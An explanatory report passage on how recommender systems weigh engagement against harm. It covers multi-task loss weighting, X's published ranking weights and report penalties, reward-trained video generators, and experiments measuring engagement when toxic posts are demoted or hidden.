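A company could instead train the network to reduce whichever loss is currently largest. This worst-task weighting can find compromises that fixed weights miss. Suppose a network can reach three combinations of engagement and harm loss: (1, 9), (6, 6) and (9, 1). All three are on the Pareto frontier. With equal weights, (6, 6) totals 12 and the other two total 10. With any other positive weights, one of those two still has the lowest total. Fixed weights therefore never lead to (6, 6), but worst-task weighting does, because the larger loss is 6 there and 9 in the other two.

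Worst-task weighting can misdirect training when a task's loss is high because its labels are bad. Suppose a harm task has a loss of 0.61 and its labels are so inconsistent that no model could get below 0.60, while completed views have a loss of 0.50 that could fall to 0.30. Worst-task weighting will keep prioritizing the harm task, where the loss can fall by at most 0.01, over completed views, where it could fall by 0.20. Such labels could come from raters who disagree about what counts as extreme, or from users who file false reports to silence somebody. GradNorm has a milder form of the same weakness, because it increases the gradients of tasks that learn slowly.

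Tchebycheff weighting, an older method of the same kind, deals with this by comparing each loss with the best value that task could reach. The gaps in the example are 0.01 and 0.20, so training would focus on completed views. Nobody knows the best possible values in advance, so *GraphAllocBench* (2026), a benchmark for allocating resources with reinforcement learning (learning from rewards by trial and error), uses running estimates. On that benchmark, a smoothed version of Tchebycheff weighting gave the most reliable results when the frontier had pronounced inward bends, like the one that keeps fixed weights from reaching (6, 6). A recommender could estimate the best value from a model trained on reports alone. With few reports, that model might be poor, and the company would then conclude too early that the report task could not improve further.

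### Do the corrections beat well-tuned fixed weights?

Papers that introduce these methods usually report that the methods beat fixed weights. In 2022, two teams argued that such comparisons were unfair to fixed weights.

*In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Kurin, De Palma and colleagues, 2022) tested adding the task losses together, each with a weight of 1, while using standard measures against memorising the training data, such as stopping training early or randomly switching off parts of the network. No specialised method consistently did better in image recognition or reinforcement learning. Kurin and colleagues suspect that MGDA, PCGrad and similar methods had looked good partly because they also reduce memorisation.

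Xin's team at Google tuned fixed loss weights instead. Its translation experiments are the most relevant to a minority task, because the amount of training data varied so much. Each network translated English into French, with about 41 million training examples, and into a second language. When the second language was Chinese (26 million examples) or German (4.5 million), MGDA, GradNorm, PCGrad and the other methods reached only trade-offs that some fixed weighting also reached. In most runs the adaptive weights barely changed during training, so the methods were in effect using a fixed weighting.

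The specialised methods did worse with Romanian, which had 610,000 examples, only 1.5% of the total. They settled on nearly equal weights, and their translations of new sentences were significantly worse. The best networks devoted about 30% of training to Romanian, about 20 times its share of the examples, and outperformed the others in both languages. A small task can need far more weight than its share of the data and still do worse if it gets too much, presumably because the network starts to memorise its few examples. The same could happen with reports if a method gave them the same weight as completed views.

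The two critiques disagree about equal weights. On a dataset of street scenes, where one task's loss was about ten times the other's, most of the best trade-offs Xin and colleagues found gave the task with the larger loss a weight below 0.2. They also showed that comparisons can easily mislead, because choosing a slightly different set of learning rates to try changed the results six or seven times as much as rerunning the same network with a new random start. On celebrity photographs, published error rates for MGDA ranged from 8.25% to 10.82%, a wider spread than the gap between methods in most of the papers. Xin and colleagues got more from using the extra computing time for a deeper network, which improved both translation tasks.

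*Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (2023) gives a theoretical reply, analysing networks simple enough to solve exactly. If the shared layer is wide enough, one solution is best for every task, and training with any positive weights reaches it. If the layer is too narrow to fit every task at once, the achievable errors form several intersecting surfaces. Fixed weights then cannot in general reach every point of the frontier, and the unreachable points may include balanced ones like (6, 6).

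The theoretical and experimental results are compatible. The theory proves that fixed weights cannot reach some compromises in certain small networks, while the experiments found no sign that MGDA or PCGrad reached any such compromises in larger ones. Nor does the theory show that those methods would pick a better compromise if they could reach it. The case for fixed weights looks strong for a company with two or three tasks and a good search procedure, but it is weaker for a company with sixty tasks, which cannot search very thoroughly.

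Later work has mostly tried to reduce the computation needed to find good weights. *AutoScale* (2025) agrees that fixed weights often match or beat the specialised methods, and uses measurements from those methods to find good weights within one training run. Recommender companies still use the adaptive methods. *MPFormer* (2025) lists uncertainty weighting, gradient normalisation and Pareto optimisation as common techniques in the final ranking stage.

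The closest recent evidence from a recommender, *UMRE*, concerns the step that merges finished predictions. Weights adapted by a Pareto method beat weights engineers had set by hand, especially on the tasks that had been performing worst. The engineers had used a rule that favored tasks with fewer positive examples and had not searched for the best values, so the result doesn't answer the objection from 2022. In a live test on a video platform with over 400 million users, the complete system raised likes by 5.5% and comments by 6.4%. Neither figure measures harm, and both reflect the whole design rather than the adaptive weights alone.

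### A food recommender with a health objective

One openly available system, the food recommender in *MOPI-HFRS* (Zhang, Nelson and colleagues, 2024), does train for health. It uses a US government survey that records people's diets and medical data. The larger of the system's two datasets has 13,282 people, 7,516 foods and 488,223 records of a person eating a food. Each person and food has health tags. For example, people with high blood pressure get the tag "low sodium", as do foods with at most 0.12 grams of sodium per 100 grams. One dataset uses tags for seven nutrients and the other for sixteen.

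The network has three losses. The preference loss rewards it for scoring foods a person has eaten above foods they haven't, the health loss favours foods whose tags match the person's, and the diversity loss discourages lists of similar foods. MGDA combines their gradients.

Zhang and colleagues measure preference by recall, the share of a person's held-out foods that appear in the top 20 recommendations. They measure health by the share of those 20 that have at least one tag in common with the person. This test is lenient because a salt-free dessert full of sugar passes for someone who needs less of both. With seven nutrients, adding the MGDA step to the rest of the system raised the health score from 37.6% to 38.1%, well within the variation between runs. With sixteen, the score rose from 60.1% to 63.1%. Recall fell by 0.1 and 0.2 percentage points, respectively. Diversity changed far more,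 as the share of all foods recommended to at least one person rose from about 0.5% without MGDA to 11% with seven nutrients and 17% with sixteen.

These comparisons are now in doubt. Vasantlal, Zolla and Zhang (2026), in *MORL-A2C*, found that the evaluation code had mixed up people and test records, so it generally checked a person's foods against somebody else's recommendations. It also excluded the wrong foods from the lists. Fixing both errors, without retraining the network, roughly doubled recall to about 25%. The earlier comparison with and without MGDA probably has the same errors, and finding out how much MGDA helped would require rerunning it.

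MORL-A2C keeps the trained network frozen and adds a small second model that builds the list one food at a time. It learns by reinforcement learning, starting from an imitation of the original ranking, and gets this reward for each food it picks:

reward = relevance + 0.5 × health

Relevance is 1 if the person ate the food in the training data, and health is 1 if the person and the food share a tag. Vasantlal and colleagues tried eight values for the health weight, from 0.1 to 20, and judged 0.5 the best balance. Higher values improved health further but damaged preference more sharply.

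| Dataset and system | Recall | Ranking quality (NDCG) | Health score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven nutrients, MOPI-HFRS (corrected) | 25.6% | 23.5% | 46.1% |
| Seven nutrients, MORL-A2C | 23.6% | 20.6% | 69.6% |
| Sixteen nutrients, MOPI-HFRS (corrected) | 25.3% | 22.4% | 64.9% |
| Sixteen nutrients, MORL-A2C | 21.5% | 20.4% | 90.5% |

In both datasets, an average of about five more of the 20 recommended foods matched the person's health needs. But recall fell relative to its original level, by 8% in the first dataset and 15% in the second.

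The improvement came from a fixed weight applied while building the list, with no change to the network that MGDA had trained. Even the reinforcement learning may have been unnecessary. Neither part of the reward depends on which other foods are already in the list, so adding a fixed bonus to the score of every food with a matching tag might have worked as well. Vasantlal and colleagues did not test such a reranker. They also trained their model on the same tag test they used to measure health, which makes a large gain on that test less surprising. They found that the model recommended a narrow range of foods.

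The experiments didn't change what anyone ate, so recall measures only how well the lists matched past meals. The health objective also had an advantage over a video platform's, because the system could look up a food's sodium content and a person's blood pressure. A platform has to predict whether the spice video will mislead someone from the few reports it has.

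## How predictions are combined into one score

The food recommender's results depended heavily on its health weight of 0.5. Social platforms also choose weights for their ranking formulas, and these determine how much extra predicted engagement makes up for a given increase in the predicted chance of harm. X has published its formula and weights, so outsiders can calculate this tradeoff and track how it changes.

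### X's weighted sum

X released the code for its For You feed in January 2026 without the weights (PPC Land, 2026). A transformer called Phoenix reads what the viewer has recently liked, answered or shared, and makes a set of predictions for each candidate post. Code excerpts on Mintlify, a documentation site, show 19 predictions, of which 18 are probabilities and one is the number of seconds the viewer will spend on the post. Four of the probabilities are for unwelcome outcomes: the viewer taps "Not interested", mutes the author, blocks the author or reports the post. X (2026) states in its documentation that it combines the predictions in a weighted sum, as Meta's value model does.

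X added the weights in August. *X published the real rules of reach* (Foreground Digital, 2026) lists 20 of them. A predicted like has a weight of 0.5, a repost 1, a reply 5 and copying the post's link 20. The negative weights are −31.2 for a block, −43.2 for "Not interested", −58.8 for a mute and −234 for a report. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* and Business Today's *X reveals what makes posts go viral* give the same figures for likes and reports, but Business Today lists the weight for following the author as 8, compared with 4 in Foreground Digital.

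According to a comment above them in the code, the weights reflect how often an action happens as well as how much X values it, so they don't rank the actions by importance. Suppose a viewer has a 5% chance of liking a post and a 0.05% chance of copying its link. The like adds 0.025 to the score and the copied link adds 0.01, so the action with 40 times the weight contributes less than half as much. Reports also need a large weight because they are rare. Frequency may also explain why a block has a smaller penalty than a tap on "Not interested", even though it seems a stronger rejection.

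An outsider needs typical predictions as well as weights to know how much each term affects the feed. According to Slashdot, Keith Coleman, X's vice-president of product, told TechCrunch that people outside the company can run the ranker. But the trained model in X's May release was a miniature version, and its predictions may differ from those used for the live feed.

### One report and 468 likes

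*A Like Is Worth 0.5* explains that the formula multiplies each weight by the probability that one particular viewer will take the action. Many people concluded in August that one report cancels 468 likes, because 234 divided by 0.5 is 468, but this does not follow because the formula contains no count of likes or reports. A report filed today subtracts nothing directly from the post's score for anyone else, though it can affect moderation and the data on which X later trains the model.

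Take a viewer with a 10% chance of liking a post and a 0.03% chance of reporting it, and leave out the other predictions:

0.5 × 0.10 − 234 × 0.0003 = 0.050 − 0.070 = −0.020

The two terms would cancel at a report chance of about 0.021%, or one in 4,680. Now suppose the model underestimates the chance of a report by half:

0.5 × 0.10 − 234 × 0.00015 = 0.050 − 0.035 = +0.015

The post rises even though the viewer, the post and the weights have not changed. An error of 0.015 percentage points in the predicted report rate is enough to cause this, and errors of that size are hard to rule out. In 10,000 views of similar posts, the true rate would produce about three reports and the mistaken rate between one and two, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

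AUC, the usual accuracy test, can miss this fault because it depends only on the order of the predictions. Halving every report prediction would leave AUC unchanged, but the ranking formula would then behave as if X had set the report weight at −117. A weighted sum needs predictions that are right in size as well as in order, so a company that checks only AUC could weaken its harm penalty without noticing.

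A version of the saying about 468 likes is true. If the predictions are right on average, and a post's scores are added up over everyone who might see it, the like and report terms cancel when there are 468 expected likes for each expected report. But X ranks posts for each viewer separately, so this total doesn't affect the ranking. Suppose 10,000 possible viewers each have a 10% chance of liking a post, and 100 of them also have a 3% chance of reporting it, while the rest have none. The scores add up to −202, but the post gets +0.05 for 9,900 viewers and −6.97 for the other 100.

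That result is sensible for a post that upsets a few people and pleases everyone else. It is much less reassuring for the spice video, which few believers will report. In *How X Decides What 550 Million Users See*, a walkthrough of the January code, codepointer similarly points out that the model will keep showing posts designed to anger people to viewers who engage with such posts and don't block whoever posted them. The negative terms predict whether a viewer will object, which is only sometimes a good guide to harm.

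Phoenix also predicts responses to each post without letting other candidate posts influence the result, which keeps scores stable and lets X reuse them for three minutes. But ten diet posts in a row may be worse for someone than any one of them, and no term in the sum accounts for this. A later step penalises similar posts among roughly the top 150 to add variety, which may also break up such a run.

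### Totals below zero

X then multiplies the sum by other factors. Posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow keep 75% of their score, and repeated posts by one author lose progressively more. If the total is negative, these discounts would raise a post's score instead of lowering it. For example, multiplying −0.020 by 0.75 gives −0.015.

The early 2026 code avoids this by changing the totals before the multipliers apply:

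total + c, if the total is zero or more

c × (total + N) / W, if the total is negative

Here c is a small positive constant. N appears to be the combined size of the negative weights, and W the combined size of all the weights. Since N is smaller than W, negative totals end up between 0 and c, below all the others but still in their original order. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* describes the same behaviour in the August version.

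Zero therefore acts as a threshold in an otherwise smooth formula. At −0.020, the example post ranks below every post with a non-negative total and has very little chance of being among the 50 that X selects from a few thousand. At +0.015 it has a better chance, though its score may still be too low.

Changing a single weight changes the exchange rate within a post, but the multipliers don't, because they scale its likes and reports alike. For original posts where the viewer and the poster follow each other, X raises the reply weight from 5 to 20. A one-point rise in the chance of a report then cancels an 11.7-point rise in the chance of a reply, compared with 46.8 points for other posts.

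### Sums, products and thresholds

Tencent's video recommender multiplies its predictions instead of adding them. The formula in the PLE paper has this form:

score = p₁^w₁ × p₂^w₂ × … × f(video length)

Each weight is now an exponent. The predictions include valid views, completion, shares and comments, and f adjusts for the video's length. None of these terms concerns harm, so a company using the formula would have to add one to account for harm. If h is the probability of harm, the company could multiply the score by (1 − h) raised to a positive power, or by h raised to a negative power.

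A threshold rule would cut the score by a fixed proportion only if a harm prediction passed a set level. The table applies all four methods to a post with an engagement score of 1, using invented settings. The version with a negative exponent is scaled so that a harm probability of 0.001 leaves the score unchanged.

| Harm probability | Sum: 1 − 10h | Product: (1 − h)¹⁰ | Product: (h/0.001)^−0.5 | Halved if h is above 0.2 |
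|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.32 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.00 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | −4.00 | 0.001 | 0.04 | 0.50 |

When the probability of harm, h, is small, the sum and the product with (1 − h) give almost the same score. Both reduce the score very little for a harm as rare as a report unless the weight is in the hundreds.

The sum and the product differ more for very engaging posts. If a post has an engagement score of 10 and a harm probability of 0.5, the sum is 10 − 5 = 5, which still beats a harmless post with a score of 1. The product is 10 × 0.001 = 0.01. A given harm probability lowers the sum by the same amount for every post, so enough engagement can outweigh it, whereas the amount it takes off the product grows in proportion to engagement.

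Because h has a negative exponent, raising it from 0.001 to 0.01 lowers the score by the same proportion as raising it from 0.01 to 0.1. This makes the formula sensitive to rare harms, but it also magnifies errors where the model has the fewest examples. The score grows without limit as h approaches zero, so engineers would need to set a minimum for h. If the model halves every harm prediction, every score rises by the same 41% and the order stays the same, whereas the same error could change the order if the predictions were combined in a sum.

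Prediction errors affect a threshold rule only when they move a post across the threshold. Two posts with predicted probabilities of 0.02 and 0.04 get the same treatment, and so do posts at 0.5 and 0.9. Posts at 0.19 and 0.21 get different treatment even if that difference is within the model's error. The larger weakness is that a threshold misses low risk spread across many posts. A thousand views with a 1% chance of harm each will produce about ten harmful views, and the rule in the table would not act on any of them.

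X combines its weighted sum with threshold-like rules. After ranking, a separate system can allow a post, hide it behind a warning or drop it. This system applies 26 fewer checks when the viewer follows the author, because some of its classifiers try to catch as much spam as possible and therefore raise more false alarms. False alarms matter less for posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow, since the viewer never asked to see those posts.

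X uses boosts too. In the August code, X could lift a post with fewer than 1,000 views to around fifteenth place in the feed if its author had fewer than 1,000 followers. According to Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a user's account of the new release, a stronger harm rule was present but switched off in December. It would cut the score of a stranger's post by 70% if the post had more than 7 reposts per 100 likes, or far more link clicks than usual. The code labels this "negativity". Such a rule needs no reports, but it would also lower the scores of useful warnings that people repost without liking.

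### Harm in the positive terms

A ranking formula can promote harmful posts even when it penalises predicted reports heavily, because it also rewards some actions that viewers take in anger. A reply adds to the score whether the viewer wants to thank the author or insult them.

Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* describes a study of 715 American X users, who installed a browser extension that collected their feeds and filled in a questionnaire about 19 personal values. The algorithm was more likely to amplify posts that conflicted with a user's values. Replies made up less than 7% of interactions but counted for much more than likes in the ranking. Ziv Epstein, one of the researchers, described a loop in which people reply to posts that outrage them and the algorithm then shows them more such posts.

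The study alone can't show how much of this came from the reply weight, since posts that users disagree with may also be more common on X. But X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, agreed that the reply prediction had been the largest contributor to users seeing such posts. Bier said the company had since given replies to friends' posts a "15x boost" and that ragebait had fallen by an order of magnitude. The published code adds 15 to a weight of 5, which only quadruples it. Bier gave no data for the fall in ragebait, and Engadget's reporter had not noticed it.

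The boost helps indirectly, by raising friends' posts above the posts that attract angry replies to strangers. It doesn't lower the value of those replies. X has since prepared a more direct remedy. According to Mick, X's spam check now labels posts that fish for replies, shares or clicks, and the label is described in the code as removing the corresponding points. Mick could not confirm that the rule was active because one switch for it is not in the public code.

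Time spent on a post raises a similar problem. In August, each predicted second had a weight of 0.004, so a predicted minute added 0.24 to the score. If the formula uses the prediction in plain seconds, that offsets a report chance of about one in 1,000. When someone is likely to keep looking at a disturbing post, the predicted time may therefore raise its score more than the small chance of a report lowers it.

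### The exchange rate moves

Platforms change their weights often. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm* noted that Twitter updated the file soon after first publishing its formula in 2023. The weights from August 2026 lasted only weeks. The table compares them with the values Mick read in the December release. The last two columns show each weight divided by the weight for a like.

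| Predicted action | August | December | In likes, August | In likes, December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy link | 20 | 20 | 40 | 28 |
| Like | 0.5 | 0.708 | 1 | 1 |
| Click | 0.4 | 0.274 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Block | −31.2 | −31.2 | −62 | −44 |
| "Not interested" | −43.2 | −55.72 | −86 | −79 |
| Mute | −58.8 | −58.8 | −118 | −83 |
| Report | −234 | −234 | −468 | −331 |

The weight for "Not interested" grew by 29% after August, but the weight for a like grew by 42%. The penalty therefore became smaller relative to likes, although Mick presents it as tougher. The weight for a report never changed, so its penalty fell by 29% relative to likes. Relative to clicks, however, every negative term became stronger.

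These December figures come from one user who read the code with the help of a language model. Kahawatungu's *X Algorithm Update* gives matching November values for clicks and "Not interested", but its wording is so close to Mick's that it may not be an independent check.

Applied to the earlier example, the December weights give:

0.708 × 0.10 − 234 × 0.0003 = 0.0708 − 0.0702 = +0.0006

Even if the predictions were identical and accurate, a post that scored below zero in August would score just above zero in December. Raising the like weight has nearly the same effect here as an error in the report prediction, but an accuracy test wouldn't detect it. X may have had a technical reason for the change. For example, if a new version of Phoenix predicted lower chances of a like, a larger weight would restore the old balance. Outsiders can't tell whether this happened without the predictions from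 both versions.

### How companies choose the weights

Tencent tuned its exponents in live tests, and X seems to have tuned its weight for "Not interested" in a similar way. The first two increases after August were exactly 10% each and the latest was 5%, which suggests that engineers were raising the weight in small steps and watching the results. A company that searches this way may never test a formula with much stronger harm terms.

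The choice of metric matters even more. Cunningham and colleagues found that platforms have trouble estimating how a ranking change affects retention. Some arithmetic shows why. Suppose 60% of users open an app on a given day, and new weights raise that by 0.1 percentage points. The rule of thumb used earlier for wellbeing surveys gives the number of people needed in each group:

16 × 0.6 × 0.4 / 0.001² = 3.84 million

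A test of likes or views needs far fewer people because each person supplies hundreds of observations. If harmful posts hurt a platform mainly by driving users away over several months, a two-week search will tend to set the harm weights too low to serve even the company's own interests.

Researchers have tried to choose weights using explicit criteria instead of trial and error. *Choosing the Right Weights* (2023), by Smitha Milli, Emma Pierson and Nikhil Garg, considers three properties of an action: how well it indicates that the user values the content, how easily producers can manipulate it, and how much error its prediction contains. In their model, users do best when the formula gives more weight to actions that reliably indicate value and are predicted with little error. For producers, resistance to manipulation also matters.

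The noise criterion can justify a lower weight on a harm objective, even at a company that cares only about its users. Suppose errors in the report predictions vary as much from post to post as the true report probabilities do, and the model hasn't already moved its uncertain predictions toward the average. The best estimate of a post's true probability is then halfway between the prediction and the average, so the best weight in a sum is half of what it would be with perfect predictions. Poor predictions can therefore lead to low weights, so the two faults that can put the spice video first can occur together.

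Milli and colleagues applied their method to data on about 70 million links shared on Facebook. The weights that were best for users also reduced misinformation and favoured better-quality sites, although neither was a goal of the calculation. However, the team used past data and did not test the weights in a live feed, where publishers would have adapted to them.

Creators on X are already adapting to the weights. Foreground Digital advises its readers to write posts that people will forward, because copying a link has the largest positive weight. X's code has a check for "copy link bait", so the company evidently expects some people to ask readers to copy their links.

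*Multi-Objective Recommendation via Multivariate Policy Learning* (Jeunen et al., 2024) describes a system that learns the weights from experiments. The system varies the weights at random and records how users respond on one overall measure, such as retention. It then estimates how other weights would have performed, giving more influence to the records that resemble what those weights would have produced. Estimates for rarely tried weights are uncertain, and some will look excellent by luck. The system therefore picks the weights with the highest lower bound, a level that the true result is unlikely to fall below.

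This makes much better use of each experiment than testing one formula at a time. But, as with Meta's automated tuning, the harm weights will be only as large as is best for the chosen measure. Caution may also slow any move toward larger harm weights, because the system has the least evidence about weights far from those already in use.

### When the score becomes a training reward

In X's system, an engineer can double the penalty for a predicted report by editing one line, and the next feed will reflect the change. By contrast, Kuaishou's OneRec (2025) generates recommendations with a single model. A separate reward model predicts how a user would respond to a video, and a neural network merges the predictions into one preference score. Reinforcement learning then trains the recommendation model to recommend videos with higher scores.

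The exchange rate is now learned in two stages. The reward model first learns how to merge the predictions, so it has no single weight for a user report that an auditor could look up. The generator then learns the resulting preferences, which are stored in its own parameters. Engineers who want to strengthen a harm penalty have to change the reward and retrain the generator, and they have to observe which videos it chooses to find out how strong the penalty is in practice.

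Even a known reward doesn't fix the result. Many forms of this training stop the model from moving too far from its starting point, and the ideal outcome is then:

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)

The setting β controls how closely training keeps the model to its original behaviour. Suppose the two scores from the like-and-report example, −0.020 and +0.015, are the rewards for two videos that the original model was equally likely to recommend. With β at 0.1, the better video becomes 1.4 times as likely as the other. With β at 0.01, it becomes 33 times as likely. X's formula would rank the video with the negative score below every post with a non-negative total, but a generator might still recommend it fairly often. If the original model had strongly favoured that video, perhaps because it learned from years of clicks, the same reward would change even less.

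However, training on a combined reward has an advantage for harm reduction. The reward affects which videos the model shortlists, whereas a penalty in the final formula can only reorder that shortlist.

Kuaishou used this method to reduce recommendations from "viral content farms", accounts that churn out recycled popular material. After it added a specific reward to discourage such videos, their share of exposure fell by nearly 10%. The result shows that a company can steer a generator away from a category it has defined, but not how well the method would work for abuse or dangerous advice, because recycled clips are more a matter of quality than of safety.

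A company can keep an adjustable penalty by having the generator propose videos and a separate ranker choose among them. OneRec performed best with this arrangement. The ranker's formula can include an explicit harm term, but the ranker can choose only from what the generator proposes, so a weak harm reward in the generator's training would limit what even a very large ranking penalty could achieve.

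## What happens to engagement when harmful content is ranked lower

When a larger penalty pushes a harmful post down the feed, another post takes its place, so the company loses only the difference in engagement between the two. Suppose 1% of the posts people see are harmful, and 12% of viewers engage with a harmful post, compared with 10% for any other post. Replacing all the harmful posts would lower total engagement by about 0.2%.

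The real effect on engagement could be very different for two reasons. A hostile post may keep people on the app long after they have read it, for instance in the comments, and people may come back more often to a feed that disappoints them less. In experiments, engagement has fallen in some cases and risen in others, depending on the kind of content, the platform and how long the experiment ran.

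### Losses that later turned into gains

Facebook gave a random group of users, which it called the minimal-integrity holdout, a ranking formula that left out some quality terms. Removing the penalties for clickbait and for "ad farms", sites that exist mainly to show adverts, made the biggest difference. After a month, these users were more active by most measures and saw about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active than other users. Cunningham and colleagues take the first result from leaked company documents and the second from a book by the journalist Jeff Horwitz, and they don't say how large the later fall was.

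YouTube's watch time also fell and then recovered after the company lowered the ranking of videos it classed as "trashy" or tabloid-style. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had risen above that of a holdout group. This account comes from Cristos Goodrow, a YouTube executive, in a book by the investor John Doerr.

Such a reversal is possible because total watch time depends on both how long each user watches and how many users remain. Suppose, with invented numbers, that demoting tabloid videos immediately cuts viewing per active user by 0.5%, but also lowers the share of users who leave each week from 1% to 0.95%. After three weeks, total watch time is still 0.35% below what it would have been without the demotion, so a two-week test would find only a loss. Total watch time is level after ten weeks and 0.16% higher after thirteen.

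People at other platforms have had similar experiences. Participants in the 2024 workshop generally believed that many kinds of quality term raise long-term retention, although most platforms lose some engagement when they first add them.

Both published cases mainly concern content that promises more than it delivers. People who click on a misleading headline soon discover that it was misleading, which gives them a reason to want fewer like it. When abuse entertains most of its readers, they may have no such reason to want less of it. The Facebook holdout also lacked several quality terms at once, so a penalty on abuse could have reduced activity for the whole two years while the clickbait penalty increased it by more.

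### When users and the company want the same thing

Few ranking changes can wait two years for a result, so Bakhshi and colleagues at Meta looked for a survey question that would show sooner whether a video makes people want to come back. Right after a video, the team asked some viewers in the app how likely they were to return "to view more posts like this", on a five-point scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely". They chose the videos at random and included ones that the viewer had skipped. They collected 63,708 answers in 18 countries in December 2024 and January 2025, then weighted them for non-response, as TikTok had done with its surveys.

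A model using data such as past activity correctly predicted 78% of the time whether someone would return the next day. Adding the survey answer raised this to 83%. Answers to two other questions, about whether the video matched the viewer's interests and whether it was worth their time, made no significant difference.

The team then trained a simple model to predict the answers from signals such as expected engagement and past negative feedback. Its output, p, is the chance that a viewer would choose one of the two favourable answers instead of one of the two unfavourable ones. The team left neutral answers out of the training data. The prediction then changed a video's ranking score in one of three ways:

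- p above 0.76: add a fixed boost
- p from 0.38 to 0.76: no change
- p below 0.38: subtract β × (0.38 − p)

The constant β sets the strength of the penalty. A video with p = 0.28 loses 0.1β, and one with p = 0.08 loses 0.3β. The team chose the upper threshold so that 80% of the predictions above it would be right. It aimed for 60% with the lower threshold, so about four in ten demotions would affect videos the viewer would have welcomed.

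The table gives the main results of a 14-day live test.

| Measure | Change | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions per user | +0.030% | +0.004% to +0.056% |
| Like rate | +0.169% | +0.069% to +0.269% |
| Skip rate | −0.188% | −0.273% to −0.103% |
| Reported content | −1.36% | −1.47% to −1.25% |
| Negative feedback | −1.527% | −1.622% to −1.432% |
| "Not interested" taps | −2.6% | −3.9% to −1.3% |

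The paper describes these figures both as percentages and as percentage points. Percentages are more plausible, because people report far fewer than 1.36% of the videos they see.

Reports and complaints clearly fell. Retention rose by about three sessions in 10,000, which is barely distinguishable from no change. Bakhshi and colleagues conclude that this approach can resolve long-standing trade-offs between growth and responsibility, but their test could not have found much of a trade-off. The system targeted viewers' intention to return, so it demoted videos that would probably have put them off coming back. People often report such videos, so the company's goal and the harm objective were already aligned.

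Reducing harm and increasing engagement conflict when a harmful video makes people want more, as the spice video might. The system would then boost the next video like it. To measure how much engagement it would lose by reducing that kind of harm, Meta would have to demote videos that have a high p but that trained raters judge harmful, and then measure the change in sessions. Bakhshi and colleagues warn that next-day returns and a 14-day test don't establish any longer-term value to users.

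Facebook's earlier tests addressed harm more directly. Its "worth your time" prediction reduced views of misinformation, and its "dislike" prediction reduced inflammatory content. The "dislike" prediction also raised survey scores by 3.3% for whether posts were worth people's time and by 4.3% for whether they led to useful political discussions. Cunningham and colleagues give no engagement figures for either test, so outsiders don't know whether or by how much these improvements reduced engagement.

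### Do people engage more with harmful posts?

Many of the workshop participants had found that posts with higher predicted engagement tended to score lower on quality. They had seen this most clearly in political and health content, and in posts that spread through long chains of resharing. An internal Facebook analysis from 2019 found the same relationship. Mark Zuckerberg wrote in 2018 that people engage more with content as it gets closer to breaking the rules, even when they say afterwards that they don't like it.

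These correlations can mislead if they come only from posts that users saw. Suppose posts have an engagement score of 1 or 3 and a quality score of 0 or 2, with all four combinations equally common, so that quality and engagement are unrelated. The feed shows every post whose two scores add up to at least 3. Good posts in the feed then have an average engagement score of 2, while bad posts have an average of 3, because a bad post needs an engagement score of 3 to be shown. The participants were aware of this problem and still thought there was often enough evidence of a real negative relationship.

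Even so, dropping engagement predictions altogether can worsen both engagement and content quality. In 2020, Facebook and Instagram gave some users a mostly chronological feed for three months. Time spent fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram, while the share of views going to untrustworthy sources rose by 70% and 20%. The normal ranking included quality terms as well as engagement predictions, and the chronological feed lost both. On these two measures, the chronological feed was well short of the Pareto frontier.

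A company also can't learn from a correlation how people will react when the harmful posts are gone. To find that out, someone has to remove or demote the posts and measure what users do.

### Hiding toxic posts

The clearest evidence that reducing harmful content lowers engagement comes from outside the companies. In *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025) describe an experiment with 742 people who installed a browser extension in July 2022. The team recruited most of them through Twitter adverts. For two weeks the extension only recorded what they did on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. Then, without notice, it hid toxic posts and comments from about half of them for six weeks.

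The extension used a classifier that estimates what share of human raters would call a text toxic, meaning rude or disrespectful enough that someone might leave a discussion. The extension hid everything that scored above 0.3. Other posts moved up to fill the gaps, and the platforms' algorithms did not seem to react.

| Platform | Share of content hidden | Change in time | Change in sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
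| Facebook | 4.9% | −9.2% | −12% (not significant) |
| Twitter | 7.2% | −1.5% (not significant) | −24% |
| YouTube | 6.3% | −6.8% | −22% |

People also saw 27% fewer adverts on Facebook and 6% fewer on Twitter. Advertisers might pay more to appear in a feed with less harmful content, but Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues found only anecdotal evidence, which suggested that the effect is small.

The size of the loss is uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for time on Facebook runs from a fall of about 4% to one of about 15%. The participants were also unusual, since the team looked for people who use social media mostly on a computer. Still, the falls in sessions on Twitter and YouTube suggest that removing toxic posts can reduce how often people visit as well as how long they stay.

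Much of the lost time went to competitors. Participants spent 1.8 more minutes a day on 38 other websites where the extension hid nothing, especially other social media such as Reddit, compared with estimated losses of about 2.3 minutes across the three platforms. If every platform hid toxic posts at once, people would have fewer places to find them, and each company might lose less engagement than if it acted alone.

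A second experiment suggests that hateful posts can attract readers who would prefer not to see them. The team showed posts to 4,120 people in an online survey and let them open the comments, which took time and earned them nothing. People who saw more toxic posts were 6.1 percentage points more likely to open them. There was also some evidence that people wanted more money to read hateful posts than similar neutral ones, though profanity made no difference.

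Any interference with a carefully tuned feed might reduce engagement, whatever the extension hides. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues answer this objection by citing an earlier experiment that cut posts from like-minded sources on Facebook and left time spent unchanged. Hiding the same number of posts at random would be a better check. *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues, 2026) reports a later trial on Facebook, X and Reddit that included such a group, but it had no baseline period for recording behaviour, so the team did not study engagement.

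In one study of 664 people, those whose feeds hid toxic posts for six weeks had worse symptoms of anxiety and depression, by 0.15 standard deviations, and were lonelier. Hiding random posts did not worsen anxiety or depression. The harm from hiding toxic posts was greater for people whose feeds contained more posts from peers, perhaps because hiding a friend's angry post also hides what the friend is going through. If the finding holds up, a ranking objective meant to reduce harm could lower both engagement and wellbeing.

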